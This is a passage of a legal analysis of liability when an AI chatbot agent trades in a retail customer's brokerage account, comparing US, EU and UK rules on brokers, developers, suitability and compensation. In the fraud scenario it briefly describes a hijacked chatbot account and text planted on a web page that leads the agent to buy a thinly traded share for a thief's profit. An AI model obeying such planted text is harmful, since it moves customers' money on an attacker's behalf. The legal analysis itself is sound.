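A user can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of opening an account, though few people are likely to think of it that early. Anthropic disclaims nearly all damages, including direct ones, which goes further than a cap. Its users also promise to cover the company's losses and legal fees if they breach the terms, which forbid relying on Claude to buy securities. If Dana used Claude, she was in breach before the shares fell. A court might refuse to apply that promise to a consumer's own claim, but the promise still gives her another reason to hesitate to sue. OpenAI requires such a promise only from businesses.

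### When the law voids a waiver

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of a self-regulatory body such as FINRA. Section 215 of the Advisers Act does the same for advisers' duties under that Act. A broker therefore cannot escape its duty of best execution by having a customer agree to "assume all risk".

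Robinhood's pre-release terms for employees testing its in-app agent contain a clause that might fail this test. Testers give up claims over information they did not see because the agent was trading on its own, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law". The waiver applies "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". In a customer contract, section 29(a) would probably void the clause for any information that a securities rule required.

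However, neither section creates a duty. If Dana's broker made no recommendation, it owed her no duty of care over the choice of shares, so the statement "all investment decisions are yours" did not waive one. Coinbase's registered adviser, by contrast, owes its clients a fiduciary duty regardless of its disclaimers.

An investor who proves a breach of duty may still recover little. When the SEC adopted Reg BI, it said the rule gave customers no new right to sue, and courts generally do not let them sue over violations of FINRA's rules either. Arbitrators can still treat Reg BI and FINRA's rules as evidence of how a careful broker behaves. The Supreme Court's 1979 decision on the Advisers Act lets a client cancel a contract that violates the Act and recover her fees, but not her investment losses. If Dana proved that her chatbot's developer was an unregistered adviser, she might get back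 the $240 she paid for a year's subscription. The Uniform Securities Act of 2002, a model that many states have followed, also lets clients recover legal costs, but it allows damages for investment losses only where the adviser committed fraud.

Liability caps protect brokers less than they protect developers. FINRA bars its members from using arbitration clauses that limit what arbitrators may award, and in 2021 it reminded firms to check their customer agreements for such limits. California law, which governs both developers' terms, voids clauses that excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but it generally lets a company limit its liability for ordinary negligence.

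### Orders the customer authorised but did not intend

Dana authorised the agent to invest, but she never meant it to put 60% of her money in one company. Agency law has long dealt with this problem with human agents. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes his principal wants, judging by what she has told him. If Dana had given her brother the same instruction, he could reasonably have bought some shares in the chip maker, though perhaps not $6,000 worth.

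The broker could hold Dana to the trade even if her brother had traded beyond what she had allowed. She had told the broker that he could trade, and the broker knew of no limit, so he had what lawyers call apparent authority. Dana would have to accept the shares and claim her loss from her brother.

With a chatbot instead of her brother, Dana has no human agent. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, so the order was Dana's own, much as if she had mistyped it. The law sometimes lets a person out of a contract she made by mistake, mainly when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake, but the seller here was a stranger in the market who probably had no way to know. Exchanges can cancel trades at plainly wrong prices, but this price was normal. The purchase would probably stand whether a court called the chatbot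 an agent or a tool.

The broker's knowledge could change that result. An order from an outside chatbot gives the broker no reason to suspect a limit. But if Dana had typed "no more than 10% in any one company" into an agent in the broker's own app, the broker might have a record of it. Under Robinhood's terms for employee testers, for example, the company logs every prompt. A broker with such a record would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed a 60% purchase was authorised. Whether a stored prompt that no employee has read counts as knowledge is an open question.

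Dana's conduct after the trade also matters. Robinhood notifies customers of each purchase. If a customer sees the notice and keeps the shares, an arbitrator may find that she ratified the trade, meaning she accepted it afterwards. The arbitrator could also refuse to compensate her for losses she could have avoided. If Dana found out when the shares were down 10% and kept them, the arbitrator might count only the first $600 of her loss.

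### Four versions of the $2,400 loss

The possible defendant depends on what went wrong. In each version below, the account ends up with $6,000 of shares that fall 40%.

| What went wrong | Possible defendant | Legal theory | Forum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chose badly | Developer; also the broker if the agent is in its app | Breach of an adviser's or broker's duty; negligence | Arbitration or small claims court for OpenAI, San Francisco courts for Anthropic; FINRA arbitration for the broker | Showing that anyone owed a duty over the choice |
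| The agent misread a clear instruction | Developer | Negligence; misleading advertising | As above for developers | The liability cap |
| The broker's system changed the order | Broker | Breach of contract; negligence | FINRA arbitration | Getting the logs |
| A thief took over the connection | Thief; broker; perhaps the developer | Unauthorised trade; poor security | FINRA arbitration for the broker; court for the thief | Proving that the order was not hers |

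Dana's original case involved poor judgment, which is probably the hardest version to win. She has no claim against the broker over the choice of shares unless the broker recommended them. She could argue that the developer was an unregistered adviser or was careless. But courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss unless the parties had a special relationship, and product liability law mainly covers injuries and damaged property. The amount would also be in dispute. If a fund of AI companies had fallen 15% over the same period, $6,000 in that fund would have lost $900, so only the remaining $1,500 of her loss would be due to the agent's bad judgment.

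Now suppose Dana had written "buy $600 of the chip maker" and the agent had ordered $6,000. She would have lost $240 on the order she intended, so the misreading cost her another $2,160. This error is much easier to prove, because the chat and the order show different amounts. But the broker has a good defence, because it carried out the order it received. Interactive Brokers' *LUX Essential Legal Terms for your IB Account*, a European version of the firm's terms, obliges customers to accept any execution that matches their order. Anthropic warns users that actions may not "operate as you intended". An advertisement that promised reliable trading might weaken such a warning. Even then, if the developer's cap on liability holds, Dana can recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

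If the agent had correctly ordered $600 and the broker's system had turned it into $6,000, Dana would have her strongest claim, because the execution would not match the order and she would not have to prove that anyone gave her advice. The chatbot's record of the order and the broker's log should both show $600. A sensible broker would correct the trade without disputing it.

It is less clear who bears a loss caused by an outage. Suppose the agent tried to sell when the shares were down 10%, but the broker's system was offline until they were down 40%. The outage cost Dana $1,800. But in the same European terms, the broker excludes liability for system and network failures and expects customers who need great reliability to keep a second way to trade. Dana may recover more if a regulator acts. Robinhood paid $70 million over misleading customers and app outages (Money, 2026), and FINRA's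 2021 settlement set aside about $12.6 million of that for customers.

A thief who broke into Dana's chatbot account could not withdraw her money, but he could make her agent buy $6,000 of a thinly traded share that he already owned. He could then sell his own shares at the higher price her purchase created. A broker normally has no right to charge a customer for a trade that neither she nor anyone acting for her authorised. But under Robinhood's terms Dana assumes all risk for "orders placed by your AI agent", and her agent arguably placed this one, although on the thief's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold users responsible for all activity under their accounts.

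Dana could argue that assuming the risk of an agent's mistakes is different from assuming the risk of theft. She could also claim that the broker should have noticed the unusual order. Several large brokers voluntarily reimburse customers for unauthorised activity, but they often treat anyone the customer gave access to as authorised. Her position would be worse if the attacker had planted text on a web page that the agent read, because nobody would have logged in as her and the order would look to the broker like any other.

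### Protections that do not reach these losses

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit that protects customers of failed brokers, does not cover a fall in an investment's value or bad advice, though investors may expect it to. According to Finder, it replaces missing assets worth up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash. SIPC pays nothing in any of the four versions while Dana's broker stays in business.

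Bank customers have stronger rights. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, someone who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft generally loses no more than $50. But the Act excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a registered broker. The bank would have had to bear most of the loss if the thief had emptied Dana's bank account, but because he used her brokerage account to buy shares, she has to argue about authority and contract terms.

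### Claiming a small sum

Customers agree to arbitrate disputes when they open an account, as Robinhood's *Brokerage Application Agreement* shows. Section 29(a) does not let them avoid arbitration, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that an arbitration clause waives only the right to go to court, not the broker's duties. FINRA runs the arbitration. A single arbitrator normally decides claims of up to $50,000 from written documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. The filing fee for a claim of Dana's size has been $75 for years.

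She could manage this without a lawyer. Most lawyers would turn the case down because a third of the award would be $800 at most, although some law schools run free clinics for small investors. She could sue Anthropic in San Francisco's small claims court, where an individual can seek up to $12,500, but the trip might cost more than the capped award.

A bigger difficulty is that FINRA cannot compel an AI developer to take part in arbitration, because the developer is not a member. Dana might need to bring two cases, and the company in each could blame the other. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) expects the developer, the platform and the user to dispute who is responsible. It compares this to the dispute over whether people who write crypto protocols are liable for what others do with them, which years of litigation have not definitively settled.

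The companies hold much of the evidence. Robinhood's promised review of a customer's instructions could quickly settle whether the agent misread them. It is less useful when the agent used poor judgment, because the record shows what the agent bought but may not show why. Rerunning the prompt or asking the model to explain itself would not reliably reveal the reason.

Dana should save the chat and complain in writing to the broker rather than to the agent. Robinhood warns its employee testers that the in-app agent does not log complaints or pass them on.

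There are no publicly known arbitration awards, lawsuits or complaint statistics about trades made by an AI agent in a customer's brokerage account. This is only weak evidence that agents cause few losses, because the products are less than a year old, the average account is small, and private settlements leave no public record.

The closest comparison is the January 2021 halt in "meme stocks", when Robinhood stopped customers from buying shares such as GameStop. One customer won in arbitration. In InvestmentNews' *Arb win against Robinhood for meme-stock trading halt could provide road map*, a lawyer called the case "a hard claim to articulate" because arbitrators do not usually see such cases. Lawyers drew on familiar theories such as breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, while a claimant in another FINRA case alleged misrepresentation and a violation of Illinois consumer fraud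 law. But in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued, largely because their contract allowed Robinhood to restrict trading.

Disputes over agents' trades could split the same way, with judges holding customers to the contract and some arbitrators giving more weight to fairness. Arbitration awards do not bind later panels, though, so a win for Dana would not settle the question for the next customer.

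### Account data

Dana can also lose control of her financial data, even if the agent trades well. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial companies to explain how they share customers' information and to keep it secure. The SEC applies the Act to brokers through Regulation S-P. But the Act lets a broker share data when the customer asks it to, as Dana does when she connects a chatbot. Robinhood states that the data then leaves its "security environment" and falls under the AI provider's terms.

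The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also limits how a company may reuse data it receives from a broker, but it is unclear how far this binds a developer that received the data at the customer's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against a developer that breaks its privacy promises. The FTC also applies the Act's security rules to companies outside banking that are significantly engaged in financial activities. A developer that expands into finance might be covered by these rules, and OpenAI already offers financial plugins and access to credit scores. California gives residents rights to see and delete their data, but exempts data that the Act covers.

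In practice, the developer's terms and settings matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic may both train models on a consumer's chats unless she opts out. Anthropic's opt-out does not cover feedback or conversations that the company flags for safety review. If Dana clicked "thumbs down" on the chip maker trade, Anthropic would store the related conversation and could train on it, even if she had opted out.

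Customers may be better protected when they use an agent inside a broker's app, because the broker can negotiate with the developer. Under Robinhood's terms for employee testers, a contract bars Anthropic from training on the testers' data or using it for anything except the agent service. A customer who connects her own chatbot has only the developer's standard consumer terms.

In May 2026 a Robinhood customer alleged in a lawsuit that Google trackers on the company's website sent advertisers information about users' holdings without their consent, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood faces lawsuit for alleged unlawful disclosure of consumers’ sensitive financial info*. The suit does not involve agents, and Dana would find it harder to bring such a claim over her chatbot because she authorised the sharing herself.

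## How does European Union law treat the same arrangement?

Suppose Dana lives in Dublin and has her account with Interactive Brokers' Irish company. She connects the same chatbot, gives it the same instruction and loses the same $2,400, but different rules determine who owed her what.

The EU's main law on investment services is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). It regulates companies according to the service they provide, and only some services oblige a company to check whether an investment suits the client. National authorities such as the Central Bank of Ireland license and supervise the companies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates those authorities and publishes guidance. Chmiel found in June that ESMA, like the American regulators, had so far applied its existing framework to trading agents.

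Interactive Brokers has offered Europeans the approval-mode connection since that month, according to Praissman's *How to Connect Claude AI and ChatGPT to Your IBKR Account* (2026). The company also advertises Autonomous Trading on its Irish website, but describes it as planned for eligible Irish clients and subject to regulatory requirements. Dana's purchase needs Autonomous Trading, so suppose it is available to her.

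### Which service does the developer provide?

Four of the services that MiFID II regulates matter here. ESMA's *Article 4 Definitions* gives the legal wording for most of them:

- Investment advice: giving a client a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as shares.
- Portfolio management: managing a client's investments at the manager's discretion, under a mandate from that client.
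- Reception and transmission of orders: taking a client's order and passing it to another firm.
- Execution of orders: concluding the purchase or sale on the client's behalf.

A broker that carries out a client's orders without advising her provides what Europeans call an execution-only service. Any company whose regular business is to provide one of the four services to others is an investment firm and generally needs authorisation.

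Interactive Brokers is authorised, and it says it gives no investment advice through the AI platforms. The developer of Dana's chatbot has the harder question to answer. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) sets out five tests, all of which a service must meet to count as advice. ESMA notes that supervisors can also use them to decide whether an unregulated company needs authorisation. In approval mode, Dana's chatbot seems to meet all five:

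| ESMA's test | Dana's chatbot in approval mode |
|---|---|
| Does it recommend something, or only inform? | It recommends, because it drafts an order for her to submit |
| Is the recommendation about particular financial instruments? | Yes, it names companies; "shares rather than bonds" would be generic advice |
| Does it present the investment as suitable for her, or consider her circumstances? | Probably, since it responds to her wish for moderate risk and can read her account |
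| Does it address her, or only the public? | Her, in a private conversation |
| Does she receive it as an investor? | Yes |

The third test is the most open to dispute. ESMA counts a client's appetite for risk as part of the client's circumstances, and asks whether a reasonable observer would think the recommendation took those circumstances into account. A company can't escape the test by collecting information about a client and then ignoring it. Ross and Lo's finding that models mostly disregard the rest of a client's profile would therefore help a developer less in the EU than it might in the United States.

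A disclaimer would not help much either. ESMA accepts that disclaimers can clarify what a service is, but a recommendation that meets the tests for advice is still advice despite a disclaimer. This applies whether or not the client pays, and whether a person or software produces the recommendation.

The developer's best defence is an exemption that ESMA's briefing mentions but does not examine in detail. MiFID II does not apply to a person who gives investment advice in the course of another professional activity, provided that nobody pays specifically for the advice. A general-purpose chatbot sold for a flat $20 a month fits that wording quite well. The developer could therefore fall outside the European rules, even though the same fee probably counts as compensation for advice under American law. A paid add-on for investors, or advertising that promoted the chatbot's share picks, would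 weaken this defence.

However, that exemption covers only advice. In autonomous mode, the model chooses investments and buys them without first recommending them to Dana. This closely resembles discretionary management of her portfolio, with her one-sentence instruction as the mandate. A separate exemption covers other investment services that a professional provides incidentally, but only if law or a code of ethics regulates the main profession, so it suits lawyers and accountants much better than software companies.

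As under American law, the answer changes if the customer makes the investment decision herself, for example by typing "close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis", one of the instructions Interactive Brokers suggests.

| Arrangement | Developer's likely service | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode, "invest in AI but keep the risk moderate" | Investment advice | The exemption for advice without a specific charge |
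| Autonomous mode, same instruction | Portfolio management | Whether Dana gave the developer a mandate or only used its tool |
| Autonomous mode, sell at 15% below cost | At most, transmission of orders | Whether software that applies a customer's own rule is a service at all |

The doubt in the second row is as serious as it was under American law. Yet ESMA has long been willing to look beyond what an automated trading service is called. In 2012 it took the view that a firm is managing a client's portfolio if it automatically carries out a third party's trading signals without the client acting on each trade. Copy trading, in which clients' accounts imitate other investors' trades, raises the same issue, and ESMA adds that the investors being copied may be giving advice.

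Interactive Brokers is probably not managing the portfolio, though this precedent could also apply to it. In copy trading, the firm that runs the copying may be the portfolio manager, and Interactive Brokers runs the AI Partition and executes the orders the chatbot sends. But a copy-trading platform usually presents its clients with traders to follow, while Interactive Brokers accepts any chatbot that supports MCP and restricts only the money, the products and the types of order. A broker that chose the model and put its own name on the agent would find it harder to argue that it was not managing the portfolio.

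The case for requiring a developer to hold a licence is fairly strong in autonomous mode and weaker in approval mode, but no European court or authority appears to have tested it in either mode. The Central Bank of Ireland could be the first to face the question, because it supervises Interactive Brokers' Irish company, and OpenAI and Anthropic both contract with European consumers through companies in Ireland.

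### When must a firm ask the client questions?

Advice and portfolio management require a suitability assessment, which ESMA's *Final Report* (2022) calls one of the most important obligations for investor protection. The firm must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, her finances, including how much she can afford to lose, and her objectives, including how much risk she will tolerate. It may recommend or make only investments that suit her.

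Other services are subject to a lighter check, called appropriateness. The firm asks only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks. If she doesn't, it must warn her, but it may still carry out the order. For simple products such as listed shares, a broker can skip both tests if the client took the initiative and the broker isn't lending her the money for the trade. Mondaq's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II* explains that the broker must in that case warn her that it will not assess appropriateness and that she loses the protection of that assessment.

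| | Suitability | Appropriateness | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Advice and portfolio management | Complex products without advice, such as options | Simple products at the client's initiative, such as listed shares |
| What the firm considers | Knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for risk | Knowledge and experience | Nothing about the client |
| If the answer is no | It may not recommend or make the investment | It warns her and may go ahead | Not applicable |
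| Would it have caught Dana's 60% holding? | Very probably | No | No |

Dana paid cash for shares in a listed chip maker, so her broker could buy them without asking her anything. The practical result is the same as under Reg BI.

For options, by contrast, the broker would have to check whether the customer understands the trade, even if the chatbot understands it well. Interactive Brokers plans to let agents trade equity options, and suggests telling the agent to sell weekly call options against shares the customer owns. (A call option gives its buyer the right to purchase the shares at a set price.) MiFID II's rules for clients represented by another natural person don't cover a chatbot. Interactive Brokers' ten trial trades don't show that a customer understands options, because the customer can complete them all in ordinary shares.

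If the developer or the broker did count as Dana's portfolio manager, MiFID II's delegated regulation would hold it fully responsible for the suitability assessment, even if software did all or part of the work. Better Regulation's *Article 54 Assessment of suitability and suitability reports* reproduces the British version of the rule. The firm would have to show how it concluded that 60% in one company suited a client who wanted moderate risk. It would also have to tell her by the end of any day on which her portfolio's losses reached 10%, and again at each further 10%. If her other holdings kept their value, Dana would have had her first notice when the chip maker was down about 17%, and could have sold for a loss of around $1,000.

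But the rule applies to investment firms that provide advice or portfolio management. If the developer is not an investment firm and the broker only executes orders, neither has a responsibility for suitability for the rule to preserve.

One European duty is broader than its American counterpart. MiFID II requires an investment firm to act honestly, fairly and professionally in its clients' best interests when providing any investment service, including order execution alone. This duty cannot restore the suitability test that the law expressly lets the broker skip. It could matter if the broker saw an agent malfunctioning and kept accepting its orders, or if it advertised autonomous trading in a way that hid the risks. Interactive Brokers has been fairly open about those risks. It warns that agents may place orders "you did not intend" and says it slows the orders they submit.

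The EU is also revising these tests through its Retail Investment Strategy, a package that the European Commission proposed in May 2023. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it in December 2025. In March, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Finally Admits MiFID II Rules Are Too Complex and Too Costly*, ESMA was preparing technical advice to go with the package. Because the package amends directives, member states must write the changes into national law before they bind brokers, so the existing tests still govern Dana's account.

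The strategy may do little for people who trade through agents. The Commission originally wanted the appropriateness test to consider whether a client could bear losses, but even that would not have covered listed shares bought without a test. ESMA has also been under pressure to loosen the rules. ESMA (2026) asked whether the current rules protect retail investors without keeping them out of the market, and Finance Magnates took its findings as support for the industry's complaint that the rules make investing harder.

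### Is Dana's agent an algorithmic trader?

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". ESMA interpreted those words in a briefing of 26 February 2026, available as RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under its interpretation, trading is still algorithmic when a person approves each order, if an algorithm chose any of the order's details. The definition excludes only software that informs a trader of an opportunity or passes on an order whose details a person has decided.

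Dana's agent is therefore trading algorithmically in both approval mode and autonomous mode. In one of Praissman's examples, a customer requests a limit order to buy 100 shares of a named company at $50. This is probably not algorithmic trading, because the customer has decided all the relevant terms.

Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade this way to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls against erroneous orders, and to notify their regulator. Detailed standards, known as RTS 6, add testing, real-time monitoring and a yearly self-assessment. Dana is an ordinary customer trading her own money, so none of this applies to her, though it may apply to her broker.

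According to the briefing, when one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading. If only one of the two is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. ESMA's example is an algorithm supplied by a non-EU company with no European licence. Read literally, this makes Interactive Brokers responsible for the orders of Dana's agent.

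A firm would have to test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should prompt a firm to consider testing again. The firm's compliance staff would also need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works, which would be hard for Interactive Brokers because it does not review the chatbots' output. ESMA lets firms meet some technical requirements through a contract with the system's provider, but that is hardly practical when customers can connect any chatbot they like. A broker could comply far more easily if it selected the agent itself.

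There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. ESMA was describing professional firms, one of which generates orders while the other executes them, and it doesn't mention retail customers with chatbots. The briefing is also a tool for supervisors that ESMA (2026) calls non-binding. And MiFID II has a separate regime for brokers whose clients send orders straight to an exchange, which would be much less necessary if every broker were already responsible for its clients' algorithms.

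That separate regime covers direct electronic access, in which a broker that is a member of an exchange lets a client send orders directly to the exchange under the broker's trading code. The broker must vet such clients, monitor their orders in real time and keep its own controls over them. If the client is not an investment firm, the broker alone is responsible for the client's compliance.

Under Article 20 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a client does not have direct electronic access if she cannot choose the precise fraction of a second at which her order enters the market. This distinguishes direct electronic access from ordinary online brokerage, where a customer's order may also reach an exchange almost immediately. Dana's agent sends its orders through the broker's systems, which deliberately slow them, so her connection is almost certainly not direct electronic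 access. A professional trader who connected an agent to a faster service could have direct electronic access.

ESMA expects even a broker that does no algorithmic trading to have controls against mistakes, such as limits on an order's price and size and checks that the client has the cash. For algorithmic trading, it also expects firms to apply their limits both to a large order as a whole and to the smaller orders they split it into. ESMA wrote its guidance on these controls after a flash crash on the Nordic exchanges in 2022. Like the American checks, these controls would not have stopped Dana's purchase.

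### ESMA's statements on AI

ESMA's main statement on AI in retail investing, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the provision of retail investment services* (May 2024), concerns firms' own systems, as does most of what the SEC and FINRA have published. It holds a firm's management responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Firms should tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot, test how their systems behave in extreme markets, and keep records of the data and algorithms they use. The statement also covers employees who consult ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge, but not clients who consult it themselves.

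If a broker instead supplied the agent in its own app, and the agent gave advice or managed portfolios, ESMA would expect controls that align the agent's choices with the client's finances, objectives and tolerance for risk. Buying the model from an outside developer would not reduce the broker's duties, because MiFID II's outsourcing rules require the broker to choose the supplier carefully and keep adequate control.

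ESMA's *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (March 2025) warns that publicly available AI tools are neither authorised nor supervised, have no obligation to act in investors' best interests, and may leave them without access to an ombudsman. It also describes tools that ask about a person's finances and risk tolerance and then give advice that seems tailored to them. This service is very close to ESMA's own definition of investment advice, which normally requires a licence. A footnote avoids the contradiction by leaving the legal classification of such tools to be decided case by case.

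The warning tells investors not to share personal data, including their financial situation, with these tools. Dana's chatbot reads her positions and balances through a connection that her authorised broker built, so using the product means disregarding part of that advice. But a customer who follows the advice leaves the chatbot without the information it needs to assess how much she can afford to lose.

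ESMA said more about agents in 2026, but still mostly about those that firms use. Its *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) found agents in 17% of the AI uses it recorded, mostly for internal work. Only a tenth of the agentic uses ran without a human in the loop. On 30 September Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). She was discussing risks to the financial system, and neither she nor ESMA has explained who is responsible for an agent that a retail customer brings to a broker.

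### Why the AI Act adds little

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and applies its strictest requirements, including risk management and human oversight, to systems it lists as high-risk. In finance, the list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for their life or health insurance. The list does not include investment advice or portfolio management.

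The Act gives no explicit reason for this, but its structure suggests one. The financial entries appear under the heading of access to essential services. A poor credit score can stop someone from renting a home or getting a phone contract, whereas a bad portfolio costs an investor money without shutting them out of anything. Another possible reason is that MiFID II already regulated investment advice, but this applies only to a licensed robo-adviser, not to a chatbot whose developer has no licence. The EU could still change the list, which is subject to annual review, according to ESMA's February briefing. The briefing also notes that the list leaves out algorithmic trading.

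The Act is taking effect in stages. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, which Dana already knew. The rules for listed high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The delay doesn't affect Dana, because her agent isn't on the list.

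### Could Dana recover her money?

MiFID II does not itself entitle an investor to damages when a firm breaks the directive's rules on suitability or appropriateness. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that national law determines the consequences for the client's contract, so long as the remedy is effective and no worse than the one for similar domestic claims. Dana's rights therefore depend largely on Irish law.

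She could complain about Interactive Brokers to Ireland's Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, which charges consumers nothing and can award up to €500,000. Most American customers have no route this cheap. But she would need to show that the broker had done something wrong, and buying a listed share on her agent's valid order probably wasn't. Her complaint would be much stronger if the broker's system had changed the order, or if it had let an agent trade options without checking what she knew about them. Ireland's investor compensation scheme wouldn't cover a fall in the share's price because, like SIPC in the United States, it only compensates customers when a firm fails.

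ESMA warned that the developer is harder to reach through these channels. Cyprus Mail's *CySEC launches guide on navigating digital finance safely* (2025) reports that the Cypriot regulator, which licenses many of Europe's online brokers, has added that people who lose money through unregulated AI tools may have no claim on compensation schemes.

In court, however, Dana would be better placed than an American customer. EU law generally lets consumers sue a company in their home country if it directs its business there, so she would not have to sue in San Francisco. Unfair standard contract terms also do not bind consumers. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the contract against the consumer. Liability caps like those in the developers' American terms would have to pass that test.

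This would help most if the agent had misread a clear instruction, such as by turning a $600 order into a $6,000 one. A court that struck out the cap could then award the whole extra loss of $2,160. For her actual instruction, she would still have to prove that the developer had breached its contract or a duty of care. The word "moderate" would be weak support for that claim, though she could point to any advertising that promised more careful investing. If the developer were found to be an unlicensed portfolio manager, Irish law would again determine what remedy, if any, she had.

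The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, would not cover Dana's $2,400 loss. The directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its recitals specifically exclude pure economic loss, which means losing money without any injury or damage.

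A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, which could have included claims for financial loss where national law allows them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, so Dana would have to prove her case against the developer under the ordinary Irish rules.

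## How does United Kingdom law treat it?

Suppose Dana lives in Manchester and has her account with Interactive Brokers' British company, which is also due to get Autonomous Trading. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the broker. Britain kept MiFID II's tests when it left the EU, so the broker can still buy listed shares for her without asking whether they suit her. British law differs more from EU law in the broker's other duties, and in what can happen if the developer needed a licence but didn't have one.

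### Does the developer need authorisation?

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the UK by way of business unless they are authorised or exempt. Lawyers call this the general prohibition. Breaking it is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, though a company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Three of the activities that need authorisation resemble what Dana's chatbot does:

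| Activity | Approval mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment | Yes, on its face | Less clearly, because the agent buys without first recommending |
| Arranging deals, which means helping to bring about someone's purchase or sale | Probably, because the chatbot drafts the order | Yes, on its face, because the chatbot sends the order |
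| Managing someone's investments with discretion | No, because Dana decides | Probably, if the discretion is the developer's and not Dana's own |

The test for advice is wider than the European one. Since 2018, most authorised firms have given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, but for a company without authorisation, any advice on the merits of a particular investment still counts. A developer without authorisation would therefore gain little by arguing, as it might under *Lowe*, that its model gives everyone much the same answer. British law excludes news and information services whose principal purpose is neither to give advice nor to lead people to trade. A general-purpose chatbot probably meets that purpose test, but a private conversation about Dana's own account is not much like a news service.

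Arranging could apply even when the customer makes every decision. If Dana had typed "buy ten shares of this company every Friday", the developer would not have advised her or managed her money, but its chatbot would still have sent the orders. The developer might argue that it only provided a means of communication, which the law partly excludes from arranging. That argument is stronger for a tool that passes on a finished order than for a model that writes the order itself.

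In autonomous mode, the developer can argue, as elsewhere, that Dana used a tool and never appointed a manager. But the FCA, like ESMA, has treated copy trading as portfolio management when the customer does not act on each trade.

The FCA's own view favours developers. It says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, because they "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision-making". A tool deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably need authorisation. Fatchett (2026), a solicitor who advises financial firms, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts that there are legal complications.

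Fatchett has a point, because British law regulates activities, whoever carries them out. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, writes that the same rules apply to a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist". A dentist who regularly picked shares for paying patients could not avoid those rules by saying that his business was dentistry.

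The developer's better argument is that it does not give investment advice "by way of business", which Mills says means continuously and for commercial purposes. He wants the FCA to examine how that test applies to general-purpose tools. The FCA's statement also describes chatbots that answer questions, whereas a developer that lists brokers in its chatbot's directory and lets the chatbot place orders has set it up to do more. The courts would ultimately decide, and the FCA's view does not bind them.

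### Developers abroad and financial promotions

The general prohibition covers only activities in the UK, and overseas companies have further exclusions. An American developer does not count as arranging deals if it makes the arrangements with an authorised broker, such as Dana's. It does not count as advising if she approached it without any unlawful promotion by the developer. These exclusions apply only to companies that do not carry on such activities from a permanent place of business in the UK. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, but that would matter only if they carried on the investment activity from there.

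Managing investments has no matching exclusion, so the developer would have to argue that the managing happens abroad, where its model runs, even though Dana, her instruction and her broker are all in Britain. A developer that does not advertise investing to the British public can therefore probably stay outside the rules in approval mode, but autonomous mode is riskier.

Under a separate ban on financial promotions, a business may not invite or induce people to invest unless it is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the message. The ban extends to messages from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. An advertisement urging British users to connect a brokerage account and let the chatbot invest for them could well break the ban, and the developer might then also lose the exclusion for overseas advice.

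The chatbot's messages to Dana are harder to classify. The promotion rules exempt one-off messages to one person about an investment chosen with that person's circumstances in mind, as long as the messages are not part of an organised marketing campaign. The tailoring that makes a message look like advice may therefore keep it from being an unlawful promotion. Mills recommends that the FCA examine how the promotion rules apply to a continuous conversation with an AI system, which the rules' drafters did not have in mind.

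### What the Consumer Duty asks of the broker

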